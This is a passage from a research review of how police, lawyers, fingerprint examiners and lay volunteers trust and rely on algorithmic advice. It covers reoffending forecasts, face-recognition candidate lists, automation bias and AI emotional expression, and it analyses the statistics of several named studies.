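After the reoffending forecasts, respondents explained why they had or had not trusted the algorithm's advice, and some explanations didn't match what they had done. One distrusted the algorithm because "I have no idea what it's calculating", but gave its advice slightly more weight than average. Another thought its forecasts were wrong, but gave them 29% more weight than average. A third wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors", but changed every forecast to match the algorithm's, giving its advice 57% more weight than average.

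Some people also relied on the algorithm less than their stated opinion of it suggested. Two people who said they trusted the algorithm mostly or completely gave it 10% less weight than average. One who wrote "Algorithms are good" gave it no weight at all and relied on experience in the courts.

These people may have been honest and consistent in what they said about AI and how they used its advice. How much weight people give advice depends on how much they trust it compared with their own estimate, whereas their comments about trust usually concern the advice alone. A respondent who had just guessed a stranger's chance of reoffending from a few lines of text could doubt the algorithm but doubt the guess even more. One respondent called the first forecasts "100% subjective" and deferred to the algorithm for that reason. An experienced lawyer could likewise think well of the algorithm but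 trust their own experience more.

The result also depended on what the researchers asked. Comments on the forecasts were slightly more positive about the algorithm than about the judge or the survey (p = 0.04), though the algorithm also drew the most negative comments. When asked at the end of the survey about the growing use of algorithms in sentencing and bail, respondents were more negative than positive. Many worried that software would miss the human side of a case. Part of the gap is therefore between what people say about algorithms in general and what they say about a particular piece of advice.

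Kennedy and colleagues use individual cases to illustrate the gap between stated and behavioural trust. The cases show that the two can diverge, but not how often. The paper does not give a correlation between each person's comments and the weight that person gave the advice.

### What police officers say

Surveys of police officers suggest that their attitudes to AI depend heavily on the task. For *Current Status and Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Application in Police Law Enforcement*, Sha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 180 officers in one Chinese city and interviewed 20 of them. One officer trusted AI to collect data, identify suspects and trace their movements, but asked who would dare to rely on it to settle a dispute or decide who had caused an accident. Another feared being blamed if something went wrong, because the public did not believe in the machines and the officer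 did not know how they worked.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 191 officers in a different city. Each read a description of a system called "Smart Brain 800". Some read that it looked up a vehicle's movements from its number plate (an objective task, in the researchers' terms), and others that it helped to identify the vehicle in a hit-and-run from details of the scene (a subjective task). The low-transparency description gave only the system's name and purpose. The medium version also explained how the system reached its results, and the high version added further explanation of its capabilities. Officers then rated their trust in the system and their willingness to use it on scales from 1 to 7.

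Officers who read about the hit-and-run were about one point less willing to use the system (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.48). They also trusted it about 1.5 points less, and this difference in trust statistically accounted for all of the difference in willingness.

Transparency narrowed the gap in trust. The paper's table and diagram appear to disagree about its size, since one gives 1.52 and the other 3.18, but the two figures fit together if low, medium and high transparency are numbered 1, 2 and 3. The gap is then 3.18 − 0.83 × the level of transparency:

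- low: 3.18 − 0.83 = 2.35 points
- medium: 3.18 − 1.66 = 1.52 points
- high: 3.18 − 2.49 = 0.69 points

Sha and colleagues recommend moderate transparency, but the gap in these figures was smallest when transparency was high. They modelled each step up in transparency as having the same effect, so their analysis could not have shown that a moderate level was best.

The trust measure probably exaggerates the effect of explanations, because one of its three questions was how well the officer understood the use of AI in the scenario. Reading an explanation should raise that score even if it doesn't make the system seem more reliable. The tasks differ in difficulty as well as subjectivity. Identifying the car in a hit-and-run and looking up a number plate each have one right answer, but identifying the car is much harder, so officers may have been sensible to trust the system less with it.

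The officers in this experiment received no advice from the system, so their willingness to use it is another attitude, not a measure of reliance. They were also under some pressure to answer positively, because the police bureau's political department reviewed the survey in advance and the text described the system as one their own force had just introduced.

Officers are more wary when the software assesses them. *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera review?* summarises research on Truleo, which analyses officers' body-worn camera recordings. Before its introduction, officers were neutral about it overall, and senior managers liked it more than front-line officers did. Afterwards, officers knew more about the system and worried less about how supervisors would use it, but their views were otherwise unchanged. In a separate survey experiment,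 officers rated feedback from AI much more negatively than feedback that came through a supervisor. The American professionals had no such aversion to an algorithm's forecasts, which were about other people.

These contrasts come from separate studies that differ in many ways. A vignette experiment can test such contrasts within a single group by giving people short invented cases and changing one detail at a time. *Contextual determinants of police attitudes toward AI-assisted policing* (2026) uses this method to study police officers' attitudes.

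Not all researchers think that more trust is the right aim. Karanasios (2026), writing with Federico Iannacci in *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, argues that officers have to trust and mistrust AI recommendations at the same time. An officer can consult a system because they believe it is usually right, and still look for signs that it is wrong in the case at hand. Calibrated trust requires both when a system's accuracy varies from case to case.

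The argument draws on work with English police forces that the two researchers have not yet published. The College of Policing's *Investigating the future of work in policing* describes a project led by Iannacci that combines interviews in one or two forces with a survey of all 43 in England and Wales. The project looks for combinations of conditions that lead to what he calls mindful use, such as trusting a system, being able to audit it and habitually treating its output as a prompt for expert judgement. This approach suits the study of mindful use better than a single trust score, because officers who trust a system could give the same score whether or not they check it.

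### Why fingerprint examiners accept or resist statistical software

Forensic examiners have a particular reason to care what a machine's output means, because they may have to defend it in court. Fingerprint examiners have traditionally reported that two prints do or do not come from the same person. Some software instead calculates the statistical strength of a match. The US Army's criminal investigation laboratory announced in 2017 that it would use one such program, FRStat.

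Swofford, Cole and King (2021), in *Mt. Everest—we are going to lose many*, surveyed 301 fingerprint examiners in 2018 about reporting results as probabilities. The survey covered reporting in general, not any one program, but the examiners' objections also apply to software that outputs a probability or a ratio of probabilities. About 18% of the examiners invited took part, so it is uncertain how strongly the rest feel.

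Of those who still reported in the traditional way, 58% thought a move to probabilities was inappropriate, 32% thought it appropriate and 10% were neutral.

| Concern about probabilistic conclusions | Examiners who agreed |
|---|---|
| Defence lawyers would use them to create reasonable doubt | 79% |
| Judges or jurors would not understand them | 79% |
| Investigators would not know how to interpret them | 69% |
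| They are too weak | 48% |
| The examiner does not understand probabilities well enough to testify | 44% |
| They would cause many more mistaken associations | 28% |
| The examiner's professional certification would be at risk | 15% |

The most common worries were about how other people would use the number. Swofford and colleagues suspect that some examiners who said they feared confusing the jury really feared that jurors would give their evidence less weight. One complained that the change was "watering down our testimony". An examiner might resist software for this reason without doubting its accuracy.

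Other objections concerned the methods. Of the 154 opponents who explained their view in their own words, 26 said the statistical models were not ready, though some of them would accept a better one. Another 18 thought nobody could put a number on a fingerprint comparison. Fourteen, including one who wrote "it's 100% or I wouldn't call it a ident", thought there was no uncertainty to measure, so better software would not persuade them.

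Supporters most often said that probabilities were more accurate or more scientific, and some valued them for showing uncertainty to the jury. But 36 of the 85 supporters had reservations.

The 44% who felt unable to testify about probabilities may have been right to worry. Statistical software often expresses the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of this much similarity if the suspect left the print ÷ probability of this much similarity if someone else left it

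A likelihood ratio of 10,000 multiplies the odds that the suspect left the print by 10,000. If 100,001 people could equally well have left it, the odds before the comparison were 1 to 100,000. The comparison raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%, rather than to 10,000 to one. Other evidence against the suspect would raise both the starting and final odds. In examiners' descriptions of probabilistic reporting, 13 wrongly treated the likelihood ratio as the chance that the suspect was the source, and nine described it correctly. An examiner who made this mistake would rely far too heavily on accurate software, whatever their opinion of statistics.

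### What a stated attitude can predict

The examiners' answers also show that practice can differ greatly from attitudes. Of the 247 who supplied the wording they used in reports, 30 said that it was probabilistic, but the researchers judged that 26 of these were mistaken. One, for instance, had supplied a statement that the examiner had seen enough detail to conclude that two prints had the same source. People who sincerely believe they have adopted a new method may not have done so, and relying on their own descriptions would have led the researchers to overestimate the use of probabilities.

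Depending on the question, roughly a third or more of the examiners who reported in the traditional way supported using probabilities, but only six of the 247 used them in their reports. The most likely reason is laboratory policy, since examiners usually cannot choose the wording of their reports. Between 1979 and 2010, the main professional association threatened to revoke the certification of examiners who testified that a match was merely possible or probable. When rules decide what people do, their attitudes are a poor guide to current practice, though they may help to predict how people would respond to a change in the rules.

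Attitudes should predict behaviour better when people are free to choose and when the survey question is about the specific decision they face. In the Dutch escape-route experiment, officers' trust in a specific piece of advice was linked to whether they followed it. A survey about algorithms in general would probably predict their choices less well. Small changes in wording also matter. Kennedy and colleagues cite a survey of law firms in which 82% of respondents said that generative AI could readily be applied to legal work, but only 51% said that it should be.

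A group's average behaviour is also easier to predict than an individual's. If some people say they distrust an algorithm but follow it anyway, while others say they trust it but don't follow it, the two groups partly cancel out. A survey might then show fairly well how much a department relies on an algorithm but help little in deciding which officer's work to check.

People's opinions of a tool are also poor evidence of how much it helps them. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Axon, a police technology company, advertised its report-writing software with a police department's estimate, based on officers' own reports, that it cut writing time by 82%. When a researcher and a police lieutenant tested the software in Manchester, New Hampshire, they found no meaningful saving. According to the National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing*, two studies that assigned officers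 at random did not find the savings that early users had reported, although officers and supervisors still thought the software saved time. Such favourable opinions may explain why officers keep using a tool.

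## Fingerprint and face comparison tests with a known right answer

Neither the surveys nor most of the advice experiments could show whether people were right to rely on a machine, because nobody knew the correct decision. Fingerprint and face comparisons avoid this problem because there is a fact about whether two prints come from the same finger or two photographs show the same person. A researcher who knows the answer can count how often people follow a machine when it is right and when it is wrong.

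### How a search produces a candidate list

A face search begins by turning photographs into numbers. Software finds the face in each image and converts it into a vector, a list of typically 128 to 512 numbers, as Carragher and Hancock (2022) explain in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. It then compares the vector from the new image with the vector of every photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. The network behind their experiments uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

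similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a and b are the vectors, each with 512 numbers. The score is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. This network treats a score of 0.40 or more as a match. A search system can apply such a threshold or just list the highest-scoring photographs, however low their scores.

In a fingerprint search, an examiner enters a latent print (a fingerprint left on a surface) into an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS). The software returns the stored prints that most resemble it, in order of similarity.

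The examiner then compares each candidate with the original. For each fingerprint, the usual conclusions are identification (the same person left both prints), exclusion (different people did) and inconclusive. The examiner can also reject the whole list, because the person who left the print may not be in the database.

This step is hard because the search picks out similar faces. Suppose a system's threshold lets through one pair of strangers in 100,000, and police search a million photographs. About ten strangers will score above the threshold, and they will be the strangers in the database who look most like the person in the image, by the software's measure. Forensic examiners call such lookalikes close non-matches.

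### What researchers can measure when they know the answer

When researchers know the right answers, they can measure the accuracy of the machine alone, the person alone, and the person with the machine's help. If someone's final answers are less accurate than the machine's, they must have overruled it when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong.

The percentage of correct answers can still hide a change in how people decide. Someone who becomes readier to say "same person" will accept more true matches and also more false ones, and the two changes may cancel out. Many researchers therefore use two measures from signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty:

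sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of same-person pairs that someone calls "same", and the false alarm rate is the share of different-person pairs she calls "same". The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes about 0.67 and 25% about −0.67. Sensitivity measures how well she can tell the two kinds of pair apart, with 0 meaning she is guessing. The criterion shows which answer she leans towards, and is positive when she leans towards "different".

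The tests simplify real work in several ways. Usually, half of the pairs or lists contain a match, whereas in much forensic and security work the right person is rarely on the list. The photographs are usually sharp, and a volunteer who picks the wrong face does not harm an innocent person.

### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

In the experiment closest to real work, Dror and Wertheim gave 23 latent fingerprint examiners 3,680 AFIS lists as part of their normal casework (*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability of Subsequent Examiner Conclusions*, 2011). Each examiner received an average of 160 lists of 15 prints, for a total of 55,200 comparisons across the study. The researchers put the matching print in some of the lists and varied its position, so they knew when an examiner had missed it. The results also appeared in a 2012 journal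 article.

Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the list, according to a summary in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025). The position of the matching print affected how often they missed it, either by excluding it or by calling the comparison inconclusive. They were also more likely to make a false identification near the top of the list, sometimes when the correct print was further down. In a real case, that mistake would incriminate an innocent person and miss the guilty one, whose print was on the same list.

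Spending more time on the prints at the top of the list can be consistent with good calibration, because examiners have limited time and, in an ordinary search, the first print is more likely to be the match than the fifteenth. In the experiment, rank no longer predicted a match, but examiners still spent more time at the top. False identifications are harder to excuse, because examiners should base a match on the ridges of the two prints, and these examiners had treated a print's rank as evidence.

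This is one of the few experiments to show automation bias in trained professionals doing something close to their normal job. However, the software is now well over a decade old. A more accurate system would put the right print at the top more often, which would give examiners better reason to favour the top result and more practice in doing so.

### Candidate lists of faces

Some experiments leave out the machine's ranking and test only how well people judge the lookalikes it selects. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) took its lists of faces from the software that Australian passport officers used to detect fraudulent applications. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an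 earlier photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the faces and asked participants whether the applicant was there and, if so, which face it was.

In the first experiment, 36 students got 45% of the lists right for adult applicants, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The second compared untrained people with two groups of passport staff. The 24 officers who checked such lists in their jobs did no better than the untrained group, despite an average of eight years' service. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces, scored about 20 percentage points higher.

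Seven people are too few to show whether the specialists' advantage came from training, practice or talent. The other comparison shows that using a face search at work does not by itself make someone good at checking its results. Officers who rarely learn whether they were right have little chance to improve.

Users' errors limit what the software can achieve. In a benchmark test with 1.6 million police photographs, the algorithm put the right person among its top eight candidates about 90% of the time. If the user then picks out that person in 45% of those cases, the search succeeds about 41% of the time (0.9 × 0.45).

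*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images From Large Galleries?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Heyer and colleagues in which professional face examiners from the Australian government searched lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. On longer lists, they chose the wrong person more often and found the right one less often. The list behind the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan had 243 faces. The examiners' faster judgements were also more accurate, probably because the easiest matches are quick to see, so this result doesn't show that examiners should hurry.

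### When the machine gives an answer for one pair

Passport gates and similar systems compare one face with one photograph and report whether they match, which makes it easier to see how a machine's answer changes a person's judgement. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person". The analysis covers the 343 who correctly judged two extra pairs of celebrity faces.

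One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label giving the decision of a computer or another person. Every pair had the label "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels carried no information.

| Label | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
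| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The criterion for the "same" label is −½ × [z(0.72) + z(0.25)] = −½ × (0.58 − 0.67), or about 0.05. Volunteers who saw this label were more likely to say "same", whether or not the faces matched. Their sensitivity was slightly lower, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Howard and colleagues conclude that labels change where people draw the line between "same" and "different" but do not stop them from looking at the faces.

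They describe the effect as a shift of one full step on the scale, based on a comparison of decision thresholds. The average answer moved by 0.39 of a step, and the shift was statistically significant for only six of the 12 pairs. A label is therefore most likely to matter when someone is already unsure, for example by changing their answer from "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person".

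The source of the label made no difference. Compared with a "different" label, a "same" label raised the acceptance of false matches by about nine percentage points when it came from a computer and eight when it came from a human. Yet 18% of those asked said they did not trust other people to identify someone, while 8% said this about computers. As in the survey of American legal professionals, people's stated trust did not reliably predict how much the labels influenced them.

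### People with an accurate aid

The labels in Howard's study were right half the time, so the volunteers could not have gained from them. Carragher and Hancock tested aids that were worth following. They recruited lay people in the UK online, who judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84 with an aid that showed "same" or "different" for each pair. In most of the experiments, participants knew exactly how accurate the aid would be. Each group had 38 to 53 people.

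| Aid | Accuracy of the aid alone | People before the aid | People with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Very accurate, with similarity scores | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accurate, but people not told how accurate | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Barely better than chance | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Barely better than chance, people not told | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
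| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Control groups without an aid did not improve. People with a good aid improved, but only by a third to a half as much as they would have by accepting all of its answers.

In the first row's test, people made about 21 mistakes in 84 pairs when working alone and 14 with the aid. The aid itself made only two, so at least 12 of those 14 mistakes must have come from overruling it when it was right. Most of the remaining mistakes were therefore due to under-reliance. People also over-relied on the aid, since their accuracy on the pairs it got wrong fell by 5 percentage points for true matches and 15 for false ones.

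The last two rows test whether people catch an AI aid's obvious mistakes. One aid made mistakes only on pairs that at least about nine in ten people had judged correctly without help. People were less accurate on these easy pairs when the aid got them wrong, and they did no better overall than people whose aid made mistakes on the hardest pairs. Carragher and Hancock had expected people to correct the mistakes on easy pairs, follow the aid on the hard ones and so outperform it.

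The group that saw the aid's similarity scores did slightly better than the group that did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants knew that the aid declared a match at 0.50, and its two mistakes had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to 0.50 than any of its correct answers. Someone who followed the aid except when the score was near 0.50 could have made almost no mistakes.

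The aid that was barely better than chance did no measurable harm, even when people did not know how poor it was. Carragher and Hancock take this as a sign that people can gauge an aid's accuracy to some degree. Participants may instead have followed it when they would otherwise have guessed, which would not have made them less accurate.

### Whether trust predicts good use of the aid

The same research group ran a follow-up study in 2024 with 160 American lay participants, who judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Before using the aid, they rated their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the aid, again below the aid's own accuracy.

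Trust did predict improvement. The 130 people who said they trusted the aid improved by a median of 10 percentage points (four pairs out of 40), while the 30 who did not trust it improved by 6.25 points (two and a half pairs). Each person's trust minus their self-confidence correlated moderately (0.32) with the share of possible improvement they achieved. Stated trust was more informative here than in the surveys, perhaps because participants were asked about a specific system they were about to use.

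Trusting the aid lowered accuracy when the aid was wrong, which happened on two pairs for each participant. Without its help, people who trusted the aid and people who didn't both got an average of about 1.55 of these two pairs right. When the aid showed its wrong answer, those who trusted it averaged 1.06 and those who didn't averaged 1.33 (p = 0.04). Trust still improved accuracy overall because the aid was right on the other 38 pairs. With a less accurate aid, the same trust would have lowered overall accuracy, so the results do not support simply encouraging people to trust such systems more.

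Nearly half of the participants (74) matched or beat the aid's 95% accuracy, and 15 of them made no mistakes. They tended to be trusting and better than average at matching faces without the aid. Participants' confidence in themselves did not correlate significantly with their accuracy, so a supervisor could not find the best reviewers by asking who felt confident.

*Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024), a University of Glasgow thesis, compared face-matching professionals with novices in its last experiment. Both groups trusted the AI less and were less accurate when it gave wrong advice. The drop in trust suggests that people often sensed something was wrong, but this did not fully protect their answers.

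### Scores and criminal records beside the face

In real searches, a candidate's photograph often comes with other information, such as a similarity score or previous convictions. Stewart and Kukucka, at Towson University, tested the effects of both on 149 lay people in the United States.

Participants compared an image of a perpetrator from a real surveillance camera with three candidates whom face recognition software had supposedly found. All three were lookalikes the researchers had found online, so choosing any of them was a mistake. In the first task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the second, they randomly described one candidate as having convictions for similar crimes, one as having been in prison when the crime took place, and one as having served in the US Coast Guard. Participants rated how similar each face was to the perpetrator's,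 from 1 to 7, and then picked one candidate or none.

| Information beside the face | Mean similarity rating | Share of misidentifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Previous similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The percentages leave out people who picked nobody. In the first task, 110 of the 149 participants picked someone, and their choices were split almost evenly (38, 35 and 37). The scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not whom people picked. A criminal record had a smaller effect on the similarity ratings, but the face paired with one received more than half of the misidentifications.

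Stewart and Kukucka describe both tasks as evidence that bias hampers face searches. Their data on the scores support a weaker claim. The instructions said that a higher score meant the algorithm had found the face more similar, so participants were reasonably using information that looked reliable when they raised their similarity ratings to match. The scores were all high, and a participant could have taken 84 as strong support too. A wider range might have affected the choices.

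The result for criminal records is more worrying, because a conviction has no bearing on whether two photographs show the same face. Similar information can also affect professionals. Stewart and Kukucka cite an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

There are reasons for caution in comparing the two tasks. The faces were white in the first and Black in the second, and most participants were white, so the second task may have been harder and more open to bias. Only 21 participants made fewer than two errors on the six-item attention check. Inattention may also explain why 22 people chose the man who was in prison at the time. The researchers suspect that some noticed he had been in prison but missed the date, and so thought him more likely to be guilty.

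### As the software improves

Face recognition is now so accurate on good photographs that researchers have trouble finding mistakes to study. The network behind Carragher and Hancock's aid got every pair in their test right, so they had to add errors by hand. The practical question is now whether people can catch the few mistakes a strong system makes.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested whether people catch false matches, using real errors from four current commercial algorithms. They compared passport-style photographs of 2,087 people with one another, nearly nine million pairs in all. For each algorithm, they chose the hardest pairs of strangers within three ranges of high scores. Pairs in the lowest range passed a threshold that would let through one pair of strangers in 1,000, and pairs in the highest passed one that would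 let through one in 100,000. Each of 801 untrained reviewers judged nine of these pairs and three true matches, without seeing any score or decision.

Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest range and 21% in the highest, so the share of errors they missed more than doubled. (The paper says at one point that detection fell by more than half, but it fell from about 91% to 79%.) Acceptance also varied with the algorithm, even though the four were similarly accurate. In the highest range, the reported sensitivity and criterion imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% from another.

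Strict settings are much safer overall because they produce far fewer false matches, although Edakoth and colleagues warn that they make human review less effective for those that remain. Out of a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers would accept about 90. A threshold of one in 100,000 produces ten, of which they would accept about two. However, an investigator may trust a match more because a person has checked it, even though reviewers are worst at catching the false matches that pass a strict threshold.

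The reviewers also accepted only 67% of the true matches, counting "not sure" as a rejection. If software produced 100 matches of this difficulty, 90 right and ten wrong, reviewers like these would remove about eight of the wrong ones and 30 of the right ones. That may be worthwhile if it spares innocent people from questioning, but it is a serious loss if the rejected matches were the only leads. The test had three times as many false pairs as true ones, which may have made reviewers more likely to reject a match.

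This experiment measured reviewers' skill, not their reliance on the system. In Howard's earlier study, volunteers accepted more false matches when the pairs were labelled "same", so reviewers who can see that a system they trust has reported a match would probably catch fewer errors than the reviewers in this experiment. Police images are also worse than passport photographs, and police databases hold far more than 2,087 people.

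### Whether results from lay people apply to professionals

Most of the evidence on single pairs of faces comes from lay people, while the evidence on list position and list length comes from working examiners. The lay results probably apply fairly well to officers who run searches as a small part of their job. The Australian passport officers did no better than untrained people, and Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government finding that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

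They apply less well to specialist examiners, who are more accurate and tend to be more cautious about declaring a match. But specialists can still be biased, as Dror and Wertheim's examiners were. Stewart and Kukucka found only one study that directly compared specialists with non-specialists, and in it misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally. Nobody has yet run Carragher and Hancock's test on forensic face examiners, whose greater skill might let them correct more of the aid's mistakes, or might make them overrule it more often.

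### Remedies in the comparison procedure

Some fingerprint examiners have proposed hiding the similarity scores and shuffling the candidate list, and Stewart and Kukucka recommend the same for faces. The two measures often appear together, but the evidence for each is different.

The evidence for hiding scores comes from lay people and is fairly weak. In the Towson experiment, scores changed the ratings but not the identifications. They did not significantly improve accuracy in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, and Ng found that they did not help people calibrate their trust when the AI was wrong. On present evidence, hiding scores would do little good, though it would also do little harm because people don't seem to use them well. Hiding criminal records has better support and no obvious downside, because the records are irrelevant to comparing faces.

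The evidence behind shuffling is stronger and comes from professionals, but it shows only that the problem exists. Dror and Wertheim showed that a candidate's position in the list distorts examiners' decisions, but they did not test a remedy. Their experiment also suggests that shuffling could fail if examiners don't know about it, because they would still be biased towards the first candidate, assuming it was the algorithm's top match. If they do know, they lose useful information, since a good algorithm's first choice is far more likely to be right than its tenth. They must then give every candidate equal time, which is manageable with eight faces but much less so with 243, so shuffling makes most sense with short lists. Heyer's results give a separate reason to keep lists short.

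In a third approach, the examiner compares the faces or prints and records a conclusion before seeing the machine's rank and score. She can then change her conclusion but has to document the change, so there is at least a record of how much the machine's output influenced her. This follows a general method called Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded, in which people see relevant but potentially biasing information as late as possible.

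The best evidence that independent judgements are useful comes from combining them arithmetically. An earlier study, announced by the University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2018), found that people and algorithms together were the most accurate. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) worked out when this holds. They used the answers of 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners and 32 students, who had each rated 84 pairs of faces from 1 (sure they are the same person) to 5 (sure they are different) without seeing a machine's answer. They then converted the machine's scores to the same scale and averaged them with each person's ratings.

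They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a pair showing different people gets a more "different" rating than a pair showing the same person. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The machine scored 0.947. Averaging helped most when the person and the machine were about equally accurate, but it still helped when the person's AUC was as low as about 0.855. Below that, adding the person usually made the result worse than the machine's alone. When the researchers combined the machine only with people above this limit, and used the machine's answer alone for everyone else, average AUC rose to 0.969.

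A person who is less accurate than the machine can still help because some of her mistakes differ from the machine's. The researchers found the cut-off using the same people and pairs on which they then tested it, so it may be less exact for other people and pairs. The newer network that Carragher and Hancock used made no mistakes on the same face-comparison test, so averaging in a person's rating could not have improved its accuracy there. Combining judgements should still help with the poor images common in police work, where machines and people both make mistakes, but a department would first need to measure how accurate its examiners and software are on such images.

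None of this shows that judging first is enough. Phillips and colleagues did not let anyone revise an answer after seeing the machine's, and no experiment here compared examiners who judged first with those who saw the machine's answer first. An examiner who records her own view may stick to it, as most of the American professionals did when they forecast reoffending. The gain in accuracy came from averaging the answers, and few police departments would accept an average in place of a named person's decision.

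Stewart and Kukucka also recommend that a second examiner check each match without knowing the first one's conclusion, and that departments add to the list faces that cannot be the perpetrator's, such as those of people who died before the crime. None of these experiments directly tested either proposal. If an examiner picked one of the added faces in ordinary casework, the department would know she had made a mistake. Over many searches, it could estimate how often its examiners wrongly accuse someone who resembles the perpetrator.

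## Whether a machine's emotional expression, and its seeming genuine, changes trust

Face and fingerprint searches return pictures and numbers, but other software answers in sentences or in a spoken voice, and its designers can make it sound concerned, pleased or sorry. Studies of whether this changes people's trust often fail to separate whether the machine expresses emotion, how genuine a person thinks the emotion is (perceived emotional authenticity), and whether the person then relies on the machine's judgement. For example, a detective may see a program's apology for sending her to the wrong address as a stock phrase and still follow its next suggestion, because the program is usually right.

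Researchers also distinguish two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust comes from judging someone competent and reliable. Affective trust comes from feelings and relationships, such as the sense that a colleague cares how things turn out. An officer may have more cognitive trust in a brilliant but unfriendly analyst than in a kind one who makes mistakes.

### Emergency officials and sympathetic advice

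In the experiment closest to police work, published in the journal Risk Analysis, Zhong and Xu tested 322 Chinese emergency officials. Like police officers, these officials make urgent decisions that they may later have to defend. Each saw one of four versions of a recommendation from an AI system. The versions differed in whether the recommendation matched the way officials reason about such a problem and whether it expressed empathy.

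Fit with officials' own reasoning strongly increased their likelihood of adopting the recommendation, and empathy had a weaker positive effect that did not depend on fit. Zhong and Xu attribute the difference to liability, arguing that empathy can make an official more receptive at first, but only advice that fits gives them a reason they could defend if the decision went wrong. A Chinese police officer interviewed by Sha and colleagues similarly feared being blamed for a system's mistake.

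The weaker effect is more troubling. Favouring advice that fits one's own view can be sound judgement, as with the Dutch escape routes. But a sympathetic sentence is not evidence about which road to close, so any influence it has on the decision is unrelated to the quality of the advice.

The experiment varied how much empathy the advice expressed, but not how genuine the empathy seemed. An official could have been swayed by a phrase they knew was automatic.

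### Warmth towards a machine, and reliance on it

People seem to start with less affective trust in a machine than in a person, even when they think both equally competent. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024), 127 people, mostly students, imagined working in a five-person team that was planning an author's book tour. "Dawn" replaced the team's data analyst, who had left. Of the participants, 59 read that Dawn was an AI and 68 that Dawn was human, but both groups read a portfolio listing the same strengths, prize and praise from colleagues.

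| Rating of Dawn (1 to 5) | AI | Human | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 3.75 | 4.02 | 0.011 |
| Cognitive trust | 4.24 | 4.28 | 0.767 |
| Affective trust | 3.58 | 4.02 | below 0.01 |

The gap in affective trust was about half a standard deviation, while cognitive trust was almost identical. Georganta and Ulfert also found no difference in trust behaviour, but their measure of it was weak. Participants chose how the team should divide its work and respond to a change of plan. Letting a supervisor hand out the tasks counted as low trust, and deciding together counted as high trust. The average score was 0.58 out of a possible 4, so most people chose low-trust options whoever Dawn was, and the scores had almost no correlation with any of the trust ratings. The study could easily have missed a real difference in reliance, so it is only weak evidence that people can rely on a machine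 without feeling close to it.

Dawn expressed no emotion. In *What you say vs what you do*, a study of 45 people by Mallick, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), an AI teammate used words and phrases that conveyed different positive emotions. This could raise people's trust in the AI and improve their mood, depending on what the AI was doing. Participants also wanted the emotion to be more intense, because this made the AI's behaviour seem less risky.

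Both results concern what people reported, and the effect may not extend to what they choose. In *Emotional Musical Prosody for the Enhancement of Trust in Robotic Arm Communication* (2020), 46 people worked with a simulated robot arm that accompanied its gestures with emotional musical phrases, single notes or no sound. Those who heard the musical phrases reported more trust but did not agree with the robot's suggestions significantly more often. Trust ratings did not correlate strongly with behaviour across participants, much as Kennedy and colleagues found among American legal professionals.

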